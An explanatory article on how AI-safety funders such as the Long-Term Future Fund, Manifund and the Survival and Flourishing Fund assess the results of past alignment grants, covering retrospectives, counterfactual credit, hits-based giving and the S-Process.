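# How funders judge whether AI alignment grants helped

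## Why is it hard to tell whether an alignment grant helped?

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what people intend, including future systems more capable than their makers. Much of the money for it comes from donors who want to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, but the money pays for more ordinary things. Grants listed on Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, include $32,000 for one person's three-month move into AI safety research, $150,000 for a young research group in Sydney, $70,000 for a blogging fellowship, about $11,000 for a TikTok channel and $100,000 towards a feature film.

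Most of the public evidence on how such grants turn out concerns four funders. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), pooled donations to make small, early grants, in its later years mostly for work on AI risk. It was part of EA Funds, a service of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the ways to do the most good with their money and time. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each on average. LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they would close it.

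Manifund, a charitable funding platform, gives people it calls regrantors budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to grant at their own discretion (Richardson, 2025, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*). The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant recommendations for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors. In its S-Process, evaluators called recommenders state how much each additional dollar to each applicant is worth, and an algorithm divides the money. SFF expected one 2025 round, with twelve recommenders, to distribute $34.92 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*), about as much as LTFF has granted in its entire history. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest of the four funders.

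A grant retrospective is a review, some time after the money was paid out, of what a grant led to and whether making it was a good decision. Anyone reviewing an alignment grant this way faces several obstacles that make each other worse.

### Obstacles to a verdict

The results of a grant come late. In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and Coefficient Giving awarded it $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund argued in *Regranting in 2026* (2026) that this award showed the early funding had succeeded. Three years is a long time to wait for information that could improve later grant decisions, and the field changes in the meantime. LTFF's managers noted in *Closing the LTFF* that few others made AI safety grants when the fund began, but that by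 2026 several funders ran high-volume programmes for the same kinds of work. Lessons from a 2018 grant are therefore partly about funding conditions that no longer exist.

Waiting longer doesn't help reviewers measure the most important result, a lower chance of catastrophe, because nobody can observe it. Suppose a research programme cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Reviewers would see only whether the catastrophe happened, and either outcome is nearly as likely with the programme as without it. They therefore rely on proxies for impact that they can measure, such as papers, hires or later funding. One Manifund grant of $190,000 paid consultants to write some 3,600 questions on hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Manifund reports that the resulting test became the standard one in "unlearning", the subfield that tries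 to remove dangerous knowledge from AI models. The grant clearly succeeded by the proxy of adoption, but adoption doesn't show whether unlearning will ever prevent anyone from getting a weapon.

A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant, and nobody can observe the second. The comparison is harder when other funders might have paid for the same project. Manifund's regrantors gave $335,000 in late 2023 to Apollo Research, which went on to test models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Manifund calls this grant less exciting than some of its others because Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. If a project is worth V and there is a 70% chance that someone else would have funded it, the grant is worth roughly 0.3V, plus whatever good the other funder did with the money it saved, but nobody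 records that probability. Sometimes a grant only makes the work happen sooner. Richardson concedes that Manifund's regrantors were not the larger backers of Timaeus, but argues that they were the first, which may have brought the work forward by months.

Credit also doesn't add up across funders. If a project needed both of two grants, each funder can claim full credit for it. If either grant alone would have been enough, neither funder can claim any. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit by averaging each funder's contribution over every order in which the funders could have joined. But it requires estimating what every possible subset of funders would have achieved, which adds guesswork.

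Funders should not assume that a grant did more good than harm. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. It expected the main benefit to come from a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. Critics say OpenAI sped up AI development, leaving the world less time to prepare. Karnofsky later agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, but he also credited OpenAI with setting good precedents. One of the follow-up questions Open Philanthropy had written down in advance was whether OpenAI still looked like one of the few leading research groups. A yes would be little evidence that the grant helped, because OpenAI's prominence would magnify the grant's effect whether the partnership made OpenAI safer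 or the money mainly fueled a race to develop AI.

People who agree that faster progress is bad can still disagree about whether this grant caused any. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant who had reviewed the correspondence gave effectively no weight to the idea that OpenAI would have failed to start without it. The defender thought it more likely that OpenAI would have had to raise its next round sooner. A critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough that attracts large investors. The grant's $30 million would then buy 30 draws and a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. But the critic accepted that the grant adds little if OpenAI could have drawn on much more money anyway, and the other side pointed to pledges of up to $1 billion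 from the original backers. The answer depends on how firm those pledges were and how much research progress comes from rare breakthroughs, and no later event has revealed either.

A reviewer may also be unable to find out what a grant produced. Funders publish payout reports that list the grants made in a period and often explain them, but some grants are left out. EA Funds says the successor to LTFF will omit from its public database any work that it and the grantee agree should stay private, and will count that work only in aggregate figures. Hazell (2026), who spent two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe. He may well be right, but outsiders can't check. Results that are merely hard to trace are as big a problem as secret ones. The result of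 a career grant is the recipient's job four years later, and a project that was quietly abandoned looks much like one still in progress to an outsider, such as the one who found no trace of a $100,000 video game after nearly two years.

### Bad decisions and bad luck

Even if a reviewer overcomes these difficulties and establishes that a grant achieved nothing, the funder may still have chosen well. A reviewer can judge a grant ex ante, on what was known when the funder made it, or ex post, on what is known afterwards. For example, a $50,000 grant with a one-in-ten chance of producing work worth $2 million has an expected value of $200,000, four times its cost. Nine times out of ten, the reviewer will find that it produced nothing, but the decision to fund it was equally good whatever the outcome. A carelessly chosen grant can also succeed.

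To tell skill from luck, a reviewer needs a record of what the funder believed when it made the grant. Coefficient Giving collects something close to this. Its staff talk to grantees about every six months, which it says is to learn whether news should raise or lower its original expectations. Without such a record, a reviewer has to estimate the original odds after learning the outcome, and hindsight will bias the estimate.

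Looking at many grants instead of one helps less than one would hope, because these funders practise hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few large successes make up for the rest. EA Funds tells donors to expect no return or a modest one from most grants. Nobody knows the true success rates, but suppose for illustration that 5% of a fund's grants are large successes and that grants succeed or fail independently. The chance that a batch of 20 grants contains no large successes is then 0.95^20, or about 36%. For a fund with a 10% success rate, the chance is still about 12%. If both funds make 20 grants, the worse fund will have at least as many large successes as the better one about 39% of the time.

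If 5% of grants are large successes, a funder has to make 59 grants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. LTFF made far more than that over nine years, but an individual grantmaker usually has not. Manifund's dashboard shows 331 grants by 22 regrantors, an average of 15 each, and several of a regrantor's grants often went to the same project. Even with 15 independent grants, a regrantor would have a 46% chance of having no large success through bad luck alone. A single large success can also dominate a funder's record. Manifund estimates that its Timaeus grant alone is worth more than the $5.2 million its whole regranting programme had cost. Without that grant, the programme's record would look quite different, even though the judgement behind the other grants would be the same.

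### An attempt at a number

One way round the missing outcomes is to estimate the effect on risk directly. Sempere, in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, tried this in 2022 for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance that began at Oxford, as an aside to an exercise in which researchers compared the grants with one another. He broke GovAI's path to impact into steps and gave each a quick number:

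- a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, before 2030;
- a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, if it happens;
- a 90% chance that the builder is DeepMind, if it happens in Britain;
- an improvement from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well, thanks to GovAI.

The reduction in risk is 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or about 0.16%. Sempere printed half that, 0.081%. Also multiplying by the initial 50% gives the printed figure, but that is a mistake because the five-point improvement already accounts for it.

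He then replaced the single numbers with ranges, including 1% to 30% for AGI before 2030 and 0.1 to 10 percentage points for GovAI's contribution. He reported a result of 0.52%, but gave it as 0.72% a few lines later. Multiplying his stated ranges gives a mean of about 0.05%, so 0.52% looks like a misplaced decimal point. Even a correct mean hides most of the uncertainty. With the same inputs, the median is near 0.01%, and the middle 90% of the distribution runs from less than 0.001% to about 0.2%, a factor of several hundred.

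Such an estimate can still support some conclusions. Sempere borrowed a valuation of $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01% of existential risk removed. Even if GovAI removed only 0.05%, it would be worth at least $500 million, far more than its budget, so his conclusion that it was an outstanding opportunity holds despite a tenfold error. The same error would invalidate a comparison in which GovAI and another centre differed only by a factor of two. His conclusion also depends on the five-point improvement, which he calls the key number. He based it mostly on the fact that Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. He could imagine a better estimate anywhere from under 0.5 points to more than 5. His ranges also exclude a negative effect, and they describe the whole centre, not the $429,770 that Open Philanthropy gave Oxford for this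 work in 2018, some of which another funder might have supplied. As Sempere says, an advantage of the method is that its parts are explicit and open to challenge. This makes it possible to find a slipped decimal, which nobody could do with a grantmaker's hunch.

### The contrast with global health

Much of this difficulty comes from alignment research rather than from grantmaking in general. In 2025 GiveWell, which directs donations to health and poverty programmes in poor countries, began publishing "lookbacks", which compare a grant's results with the original forecast. One of them examined mosquito-net distributions in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The campaigns reached different provinces at different times, so GiveWell's researchers could compare children by when they were born relative to the local campaign. They found that the nets cut the risk of death by around a quarter,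 according to GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026), and they had three independent sources of data to compare.

GiveWell's measurements also change its decisions. In 2022 it granted about $65 million for chlorine dispensers at water points. Independent surveys later showed that roughly a third as many people used the dispensers as GiveWell had estimated, and it did not renew the grant, according to its *Looking Back to Give Better*. An early $17 million grant funded cash incentives to vaccinate children in Nigeria, and that programme proved about twice as cost-effective as forecast and saved around 8,000 lives. This feedback loop works because somebody can count deaths and water samples within a few years.

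Even when a grant's intended outcome can be measured, it can be hard to tell what would have happened without the grant. GiveWell spent $13 million on advice to Tanzania's government about treating childhood pneumonia, and the share of health facilities stocking the right antibiotic rose from about 48% to 90%. But the government was already working towards this, so GiveWell could only gather indirect evidence that the grant had helped. For example, stocks of this drug grew faster than stocks of medicines the grant had not targeted. GiveWell is less confident in this finding than in its others. Advice to a government is probably the closest thing in GiveWell's portfolio to a grant for AI policy work, and here GiveWell at least knew which outcome to measure.

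Outside assessors adjust their methods to the difference between GiveWell and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, examined both in 2023. Its report *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* includes checks of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations. Giving What We Can recommended LTFF because the fund had good applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and room to use more money.

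Oliver Habryka, one of LTFF's managers, wrote to a critic in 2024 that donors should not expect analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's from anyone who funds work on the long-term future, and that anyone who offers it is lying to them. He said donors who want that standard should stay with global health, though he did not recommend this because he thought their expected impact there would probably be smaller by several orders of magnitude. That belief is itself an estimate like the GovAI one, and it depends on the same uncertain number.

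## What did people find when they went back to past grants?

A few people have tried to judge past grants despite these obstacles. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere looked at what had become of the people and projects that LTFF funded in November 2018 and April 2019. By then they had had at least two years to produce something. He briefly searched for each one on Google and two community forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and contacted few of them, hoping to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved the purpose the fund gave for it, or something about as valuable if the plan had changed.

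| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He skipped five more grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

Sempere called this a 30 to 40% success rate and found it intuitively disappointing, but his table supports a higher figure. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. Without the six grants he could find little about, the rate is 11 out of 17, or 65%. He doesn't explain his range, but it could come from counting only the grants that beat expectations (6 of those 17, or 35%) or from counting all 28 grants, including the five he never assessed (11 of 28, or 39%).

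The true success rate depends mostly on the six grants whose outcomes are unknown. It is 48% if they all failed and 74% if they all succeeded. These grants were also larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the rest. Sempere was at first inclined to count a grant as a failure if he found no results from it, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

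It is also unclear what a good success rate would be. Sempere suggested that a low rate may mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. By the same logic, a reader who prefers the 65% figure could worry that the fund was taking too little risk. Of the 17 grants with a verdict, six beat expectations, five met them and six fell short. A funder with accurate expectations would see roughly this split, whether those expectations were high or low.

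### What the verdicts rest on

Sempere published his reasoning for only two grants. One was $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view (8 when recalculated from his inputs), or roughly 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income. He rated the grant more successful than expected. But he said the important question was whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, and he had no measure of that.

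Later evidence on this point is anecdotal. In the comments on *Review of past grants*, the 2024 forum post about the missing video game, one person knew of people who trace their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos. Commenters also disagreed about Universal Paperclips, a game about a runaway AI, which more than 450,000 people played in its first 11 days. One had never heard of anyone going into technical safety work because of the game, and estimated its traceable long-term impact at about zero. Another knew several people who had picked up safety ideas from it and guessed that it was worth more than $100,000. When people in the field disagree this much about a famous game, a brief web search won't settle what a small grant achieved.

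The second published example was a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre running until 2020, when it became financially independent, and that it now held 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere found the project hard to evaluate as a non-Russian and relied largely on the organiser's word in rating it as successful as expected.

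The most useful finding for grantmakers is that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do performed significantly better. This suggests funding people only after they have shown, unpaid, that they can do the work. Sempere notes that this approach has tradeoffs, an obvious one being that not everyone can afford to work for free. The evidence is also thin. It comes from at most 17 grants, and outsiders can't check it because he kept the other verdicts private. People with a track record also tend to be easier to find online, so a web search may make them look more successful than they were.

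Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, counted two significant mistakes and half a dozen minor ones in the review. If both significant mistakes had counted failures as successes, the success rate among the 17 grants would fall from 65% to 53%, and if both had counted successes as failures, it would rise to 76%.

Some of the grants had little to do with alignment. The fund's payout report for the second round, *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), lists a one-day biosecurity summit and a postdoctoral position on the psychology of effective altruism. The results are therefore evidence about how well LTFF's managers picked speculative projects in general.

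Nobody seems to have published a later review of LTFF grants as large as this one, which covered 23 grants, less than 3% of those the fund eventually made. One commenter on *Review of past grants* found in 2022 that EA Funds had never published an assessment of its grants after making them. A member of the fund's team said in 2024 that the fund had commissioned some retrospective work but was unhappy with the results. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's managers attribute its track record to the judgement of particular people, but they don't assess that record. Giving What We Can's 2023 evaluation of the fund did not go through its grants one by one.

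The nearest equivalent is from a different funder. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* follows up the grants that the blog's author made from late 2021 onwards, in AI and many other fields. It gives the grantees' own accounts of their progress one or three years after the award. Many had not replied, and some said the author's request had gone to spam. The first project on the list, on antibiotics, has no three-year update.

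### Nine Open Philanthropy grants compared

A count of successes gives every grant the same weight, so the table above would look the same even if a single grant had produced 99% of the value. Sempere addressed this in a 2022 experiment, which also contained the GovAI estimate. It covered nine AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2018, including $100,000 for a Stanford project on machine learning security and $1,145,000 for AI safety research at Berkeley. Six researchers whose judgement he trusted, all with some knowledge of the field, estimated in hindsight the counterfactual impact of each grant relative to the others.

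They began with two methods. In the first, an app showed them pairs of grants, and they said how many times more valuable one was than the other. In the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, then compared the reference grants with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. They gave each answer as a range they thought was 90% likely to contain the true value.

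A researcher's two ranges for the same grant often did not overlap. Five of the researchers used both methods on all nine grants, and in 19 of these 45 cases one range lay entirely above the other. For one researcher this happened with six of the nine grants. If each range contains the true value 90% of the time, both contain it at least 80% of the time, and whenever both contain it they overlap. At most 20% of the pairs should therefore fail to overlap, but 42% did. Either the researchers were much too confident or the two methods led them to answer different questions. Sempere also thought the ranges were too narrow, and suspected that some participants had estimated expected values instead of actual ones because his instructions were unclear.

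The researchers agreed more about how value was distributed across the grants. Many of them assigned most of the value to a single grant. One researcher gave 71% to the Oxford grant for GovAI's work and 21% to a scholarship for two researchers, which left 8% for the other seven grants. The Oxford grant cost less than half as much as either of the two largest. The researchers widely considered some grants nearly worthless, and they disagreed about how much harm a grant could have done. If LTFF's grants follow the same pattern, its success rate matters much less than whether its few best grants were very good. Sempere's earlier categories can't show how good those grants were.

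About a month after the first estimates, most of the group met for an hour to discuss each grant. They then made new estimates by dividing roughly 100 points among the grants, and this time different people's ranges mostly overlapped. But wide ranges overlap easily, and for the Oxford grant one researcher's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another's from −16 to 54. All six ranges for that grant overlapped only between 48 and 54.

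Agreement reached this way is weak evidence of accuracy. The participants may have pooled their knowledge or sensibly deferred to whoever knew most about each grant, but they may also have given in to social pressure. Sempere regards the convergence as a weak positive sign and suggests checking it against estimates from a separate group. The six participants were not fully independent even before they talked, because he had chosen them from his friends and colleagues and given them a briefing that included some of his opinions. They also gave their estimates in a different way in the second round, so the discussion may not explain all of the convergence.

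### Manifund's favourites and misfits

Sempere worked for neither of the funders whose grants he examined, whereas Manifund has reviewed its own grants. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) picked three grants he especially liked and three that fitted the regranting programme less well, and described his views as low-confidence.

Richardson's favourites were the first funding for Timaeus, $37,000 for the newsletter ChinaTalk, and $9,000 for a survey of AI safety research in 2024. ChinaTalk's audience grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers after its first grant, and it covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media noticed it. The survey attracted about half as many upvotes as the previous edition, and a planned version for policymakers never appeared. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors who paid for the survey, was less sure than Richardson that it had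 been a particularly good grant. Richardson said he would have endorsed it even if he had known the result in advance.

Richardson's most serious doubt was about $200,000 that the regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner gave to Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, to pilot a new benchmark. The project was confidential, so other funders could learn little from the grant, and Epoch already had substantial funding from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Richardson also worried that a successful benchmark might do harm by speeding up AI progress. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding correct answers, and a good benchmark can supply the questions and the scoring. He pointed to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI had commissioned from Epoch. OpenAI had sole access to the problems, except for a portion held back for testing. Richardson accepted that people disagree about whether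 faster AI progress is bad, and that he did not know who would own the new benchmark.

The second grant that fit regranting poorly was $250,000 for AI Safety & Society, a publishing platform that launched as AI Frontiers. The platform is a project of the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks runs. Hendrycks made the grant and became the platform's editor-in-chief. Richardson thought this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting, because a donor who admires Hendrycks's own projects can give directly to his organisation. Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old, and that his earlier grant for the test of hazardous knowledge was a better example because it was similar and had had more time to show results. Manifund now counts that earlier grant among its greatest successes.

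The third grant was $100,000 from Adam Gleave to SaferAI, which works on AI risk management and policy. Richardson feared that the organisation was growing faster than its inexperienced leaders could handle. Gleave defended the grant, arguing that SaferAI was one of very few such groups with any influence in the EU and that it could not take money from Open Philanthropy.

These judgements rest mostly on what was known when the grants were made. Richardson complained about size, secrecy, existing funding and conflicts of interest, all of which the regrantors knew about at the time, and AI Frontiers and SaferAI had had little time to show results. Manifund added that it wasn't calling the three grants bad, only saying that they didn't show what regranting could do better than other ways of giving. But the three grants totalled $550,000, nearly three times what the favourites received and more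 than a tenth of all the money on Manifund's dashboard.

### The 53-fold return

Manifund (2026) estimated the return on its best-known grant by treating the recipient, Timaeus, as a startup and its donors as investors. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors and most of the rest from SFF. Three years later Resolution received its $160 million grant. Manifund estimated that about half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus and about half from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. It credited Timaeus with only 20% of the grant, or $32 million, because Geoffrey Irving, who came from the institute, was so important. Dividing $32 million by $599,700 gives a 53-fold return, which would make Manifund's $143,000 worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole programme cost.

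The 20% is a guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. The grant may also total less than $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and how much computing power the organisation needs.

| Share credited to Timaeus | Manifund's stake, using $160m | Manifund's stake, using $108m |
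|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.9m (13-fold) | $1.3m (9-fold) |
| 10% | $3.8m (27-fold) | $2.6m (18-fold) |
| 20% | $7.6m (53-fold) | $5.2m (36-fold) |
| 50% | $19.1m (133-fold) | $12.9m (90-fold) |

If the full $160 million is counted, the grant covers the cost of the whole programme as long as Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit. If only the firm amount is counted, Timaeus needs about 20%. A higher share is defensible, since four of Resolution's seven listed founders came from Timaeus. But Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as support for a new organisation led by Irving, which suggests a lower share.

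The startup analogy also ignores dilution. Manifund assumes that donors buy the same fraction of the organisation's impact each year, so the fraction cancels out of the ratio. But in a startup, each new round of investment dilutes the earlier investors. If donors bought 15% every year, the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would leave the 2023 donors with 0.85³, or 61%, of their original stake. The return would then be 33-fold and Manifund's stake would be worth $4.7 million, less than the programme cost.

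A larger problem is that the calculation measures money raised, not risk reduced. A startup's valuation reflects the profits investors expect, which eventually arrive or don't, whereas the $160 million is what Coefficient Giving has committed to spend in the hope of making AI safer. Resolution says all of its research bets could fail. If they do, Manifund's formula will still show a 53-fold return. The formula also treats a dollar raised in 2026 like a dollar raised in 2023, although large grants have become much easier to get. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants of over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

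The figure also doesn't account for what would have happened without Manifund. In 2025 Richardson thought it "probable" that Timaeus would have received its later funding anyway. If Timaeus had more than about a one-in-three chance of reaching the same position without Manifund, the expected value of the $143,000 falls below $5.2 million, even assuming the 20% share and the full $160 million.

Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of Timaeus, gave Manifund more credit, saying he was "pretty sure" that its public support had played a significant role in attracting later funders. Manifund also thinks the months Timaeus gained were very valuable, citing a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when AI research becomes fully automated. That may be a good reason to fund projects quickly, but the value of a few months' head start is not the same thing as a fifth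 of Resolution's grant.

Manifund also chose the case because it went well, and says that Timaeus could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 in these terms. It argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove a programme's value. That is right about total value, provided none of the other grants did serious harm, and Richardson's worry about the Epoch grant is a reason not to assume this. Because luck matters so much, a few successes are much weaker evidence of the regrantors' skill, which donors need to judge when deciding whether to fund another year.

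Manifund also listed five other successes. One was a $7,200 grant that let the philosopher Rob Long spend five weeks on AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested one of Anthropic's models for signs of welfare. To help choose the list, Manifund asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank its past grants in retrospect. All six published successes were in Claude's top eight. Manifund thought the ranking was pretty good, but the only check it reports is that its own staff largely agreed with it.

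## How do grantmakers choose and learn when outcomes are unknown?

Retrospectives cover too few grants and arrive too late to guide most decisions, so grantmakers rely on rules of thumb, many of which exist because time is short. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) describes serving as a recommender for the fund, with well over 100 applications to evaluate and about $1 million depending on his ratings alone. He read most applications once, judged that they were unlikely to clear his bar, and moved on. Even for the promising ones, he usually did no more than a 30-to-60-minute phone call, and he rarely spent longer than that on them off the phone. In 2021, his first round, he had found few great opportunities and enough money for all of them. By 2024 he knew the money would run out before he had funded even his favourites, so he stopped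 investigating any organisation that didn't quickly stand out.

He felt most confident when he had a single signal that was very hard to fake, such as someone he trusted working on the project or vouching for it, or an impressive piece of work he could check himself. Anyone can write a polished application, but good researchers will rarely stake their reputation on a weak project. This approach also fits Sempere's finding that people with relevant experience did better.

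Relying on trusted contacts favours insiders, as Mowshowitz admits. He tried to correct for this, doubted that he had done enough, and apologised to outsiders whose projects he might have funded with more time. Manifund treats personal knowledge of applicants as an advantage. Evan Hubinger, the main regrantor behind the first Timaeus grant, had mentored Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland in a training programme. Richardson calls this the sweet spot for regranting, because donors may know that Hubinger is an expert without knowing which of his former students deserve funding.

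Mowshowitz also gave extra weight to projects that other funders would find hard to assess. He expected METR, which tests advanced AI models, to raise money elsewhere because of its strong reputation. He valued a small contribution to it as an endorsement and saved most of his budget for projects with fewer other sources of funding. He gave lower ratings to programmes that recruit and train people, partly because he expected other recommenders to rate them highly. Predicting what other funders will support is a way to estimate counterfactual impact without data on it.

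This rule risks adverse selection. A project may lack funders because it is hard to understand, or because other funders looked closely and found something wrong. A recommender with half an hour can't easily tell which. Zach, a recommender in SFF's 2026 round, suggests in *SFF is very suboptimal* that SFF may not be set up to handle this. Its recommenders often lack information about applicants that professional grantmakers have.

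Manifund drew its rules of thumb from a review of three grants that were a poor fit for regranting. A colleague of Richardson noticed that they tended to be grants of $100,000 or more to established organisations that already had plenty of money. Each also came from a single, extremely busy regrantor. Such a grant probably adds little to what other funders already know or would pay for. But the same colleague pointed out that most regrants have only one regrantor, and that busy people are often busy because they are good. He also recalled the opposite problem, a "game of chicken" in which regrantors agreed that Timaeus and Apollo were obviously worth funding but each waited for someone else to pay. Nobody has tested whether the warning signs predict poor results.

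Grantmakers also have to compare very different goods, such as a trained researcher and a policy paper. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked readers with experience in alignment to value such goods relative to one extra technical researcher. The median of 50 usable responses valued that researcher as highly as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker. One commenter noted that even $100,000, rounding down, was four to five times the cost of adding a place at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Another replied that this doesn't show MATS should expand, because the last person admitted is usually weaker than the average and someone else paid for much of their earlier training. The survey responses varied so widely that the blogger recommended using them only as a very rough starting point.

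### How the S-Process divides the money

SFF's S-Process combines the judgements of several people who may disagree completely. As Mowshowitz describes the 2024 version, it works like this:

1. Applicants fill in a form, which goes first to SFF's Speculators, people with budgets for fast grants. Anyone who receives at least $10,000 from them enters the main round. Recommenders may also consider other applicants.
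2. Recommenders read applications, interview some applicants, and meet three or four times for three hours. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, which shows how much the next dollar is worth at every level of funding.
3. Tallinn and any other funders decide how much money each recommender will direct.
4. An algorithm takes the recommenders in turn. On each turn it assigns $1,000 of that recommender's money to the applicant whose next dollar they value most, given what everyone has assigned so far. It stops when the money runs out.
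5. SFF subtracts any fast grant that an applicant has already received.

An applicant therefore needs one recommender's strong support more than it needs general approval. Suppose two recommenders have $100,000 each, and three projects can each use $100,000. The first recommender values a dollar to Alpha at 10, to Beta at 9 and to Gamma at 0. The second values a dollar to Gamma at 10, to Beta at 9 and to Alpha at 0. Alpha and Gamma get all the money. Beta gets nothing, although its average rating is 9 and Alpha and Gamma each average 5. SFF partly corrects for this by adding a virtual recommender whose values are the average of the real recommenders' values.

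Funding by champions suits hits-based giving because promising long shots often divide experts and would lose a vote. It also allows funding for projects that most recommenders dislike. A recommender who thinks a project would do harm can do little more than withhold their own money and argue against it.

The curves may also understate how much better the best projects are. In 2021 none of the recommenders entered values that differed by orders of magnitude, so their numbers worked more like a ranking. If one project's first dollar is 100 times as valuable as another's, a recommender should keep funding it until the value of its next dollar has fallen 100-fold. If the recommender enters a ratio of only two, the algorithm starts funding the weaker project once the value of the stronger project's next dollar has halved. The researchers in Sempere's experiment often attributed most of the value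 to a single grant, so this error could matter a lot.

### Ratings in place of results

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also gives its Speculators a substitute for a feedback loop by raising or lowering their budgets according to how recommenders rate their grants in the next round. In early 2025 it had about 40 Speculators with a combined budget of roughly $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) explains the budget calculation with a hypothetical Speculator, Alice, who has a budget of $200,000.

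Alice recommends a $50,000 grant to the Beta Institute, which leaves her $150,000. In the next round, recommenders state how much that $50,000 was worth compared with the best dollar anyone granted in the round. The best dollar counts as $1, so the grant's value can't exceed $50,000. In the example, they value it at $33,000. SFF multiplies this by 3, which gives $99,000, and adds the result to Alice's remaining budget. She now has $249,000, which she can use only to recommend grants.

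Tallinn chooses a total sum for refilling the Speculators' budgets, and SFF divides it by the combined rated value of all their grants to get the multiplier. Suppose the Speculators have granted $8 million and recommenders value those grants at $4 million. If Tallinn sets aside $8 million, the multiplier is 2 and the programme stays the same size. A grant then increases its Speculator's budget only if recommenders rate it above the average of 50 cents on the dollar. If he sets aside $12 million, the multiplier is 3 and a rating above 33 cents is enough. At that multiplier, Alice's grant, rated at 66 cents, nearly doubled its money. A growing budget can therefore mean that a Speculator chose well, that the other Speculators chose badly, or that Tallinn wanted a larger programme.

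A Speculator who also serves as a recommender could rate her own grant highly and refill her own budget, so SFF removes her values from the calculation when it settles that grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names the nine of twelve recommenders who agreed to be named, and five of those nine also appear on SFF's public list of Speculators. Those five could still rate one another's grants, so the rule doesn't make the judges independent of the people they judge.

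A Speculator can approve a grant within a week of the request, while the main round takes five months from the application deadline to a decision. A member of SFF's team said that Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. Speculators can learn what the recommenders think within about a year. A Speculator who recognises a good project early gets more money to make further grants.

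But the recommenders haven't seen the final outcome either. Alice's $99,000 shows that later judges liked the Beta Institute, which may have been only a few months into its work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says she can best grow her budget by making grants that the next round will value highly. If she and the recommenders overrate the same line of research, the ratings will reinforce the mistake. A Speculator who is right when the recommenders are wrong loses influence. With a rating of 66 cents on every grant and a multiplier of 3, Alice's budget would grow almost eightfold in three rounds, to about $1.6 million, possibly before anyone knew whether the research worked.

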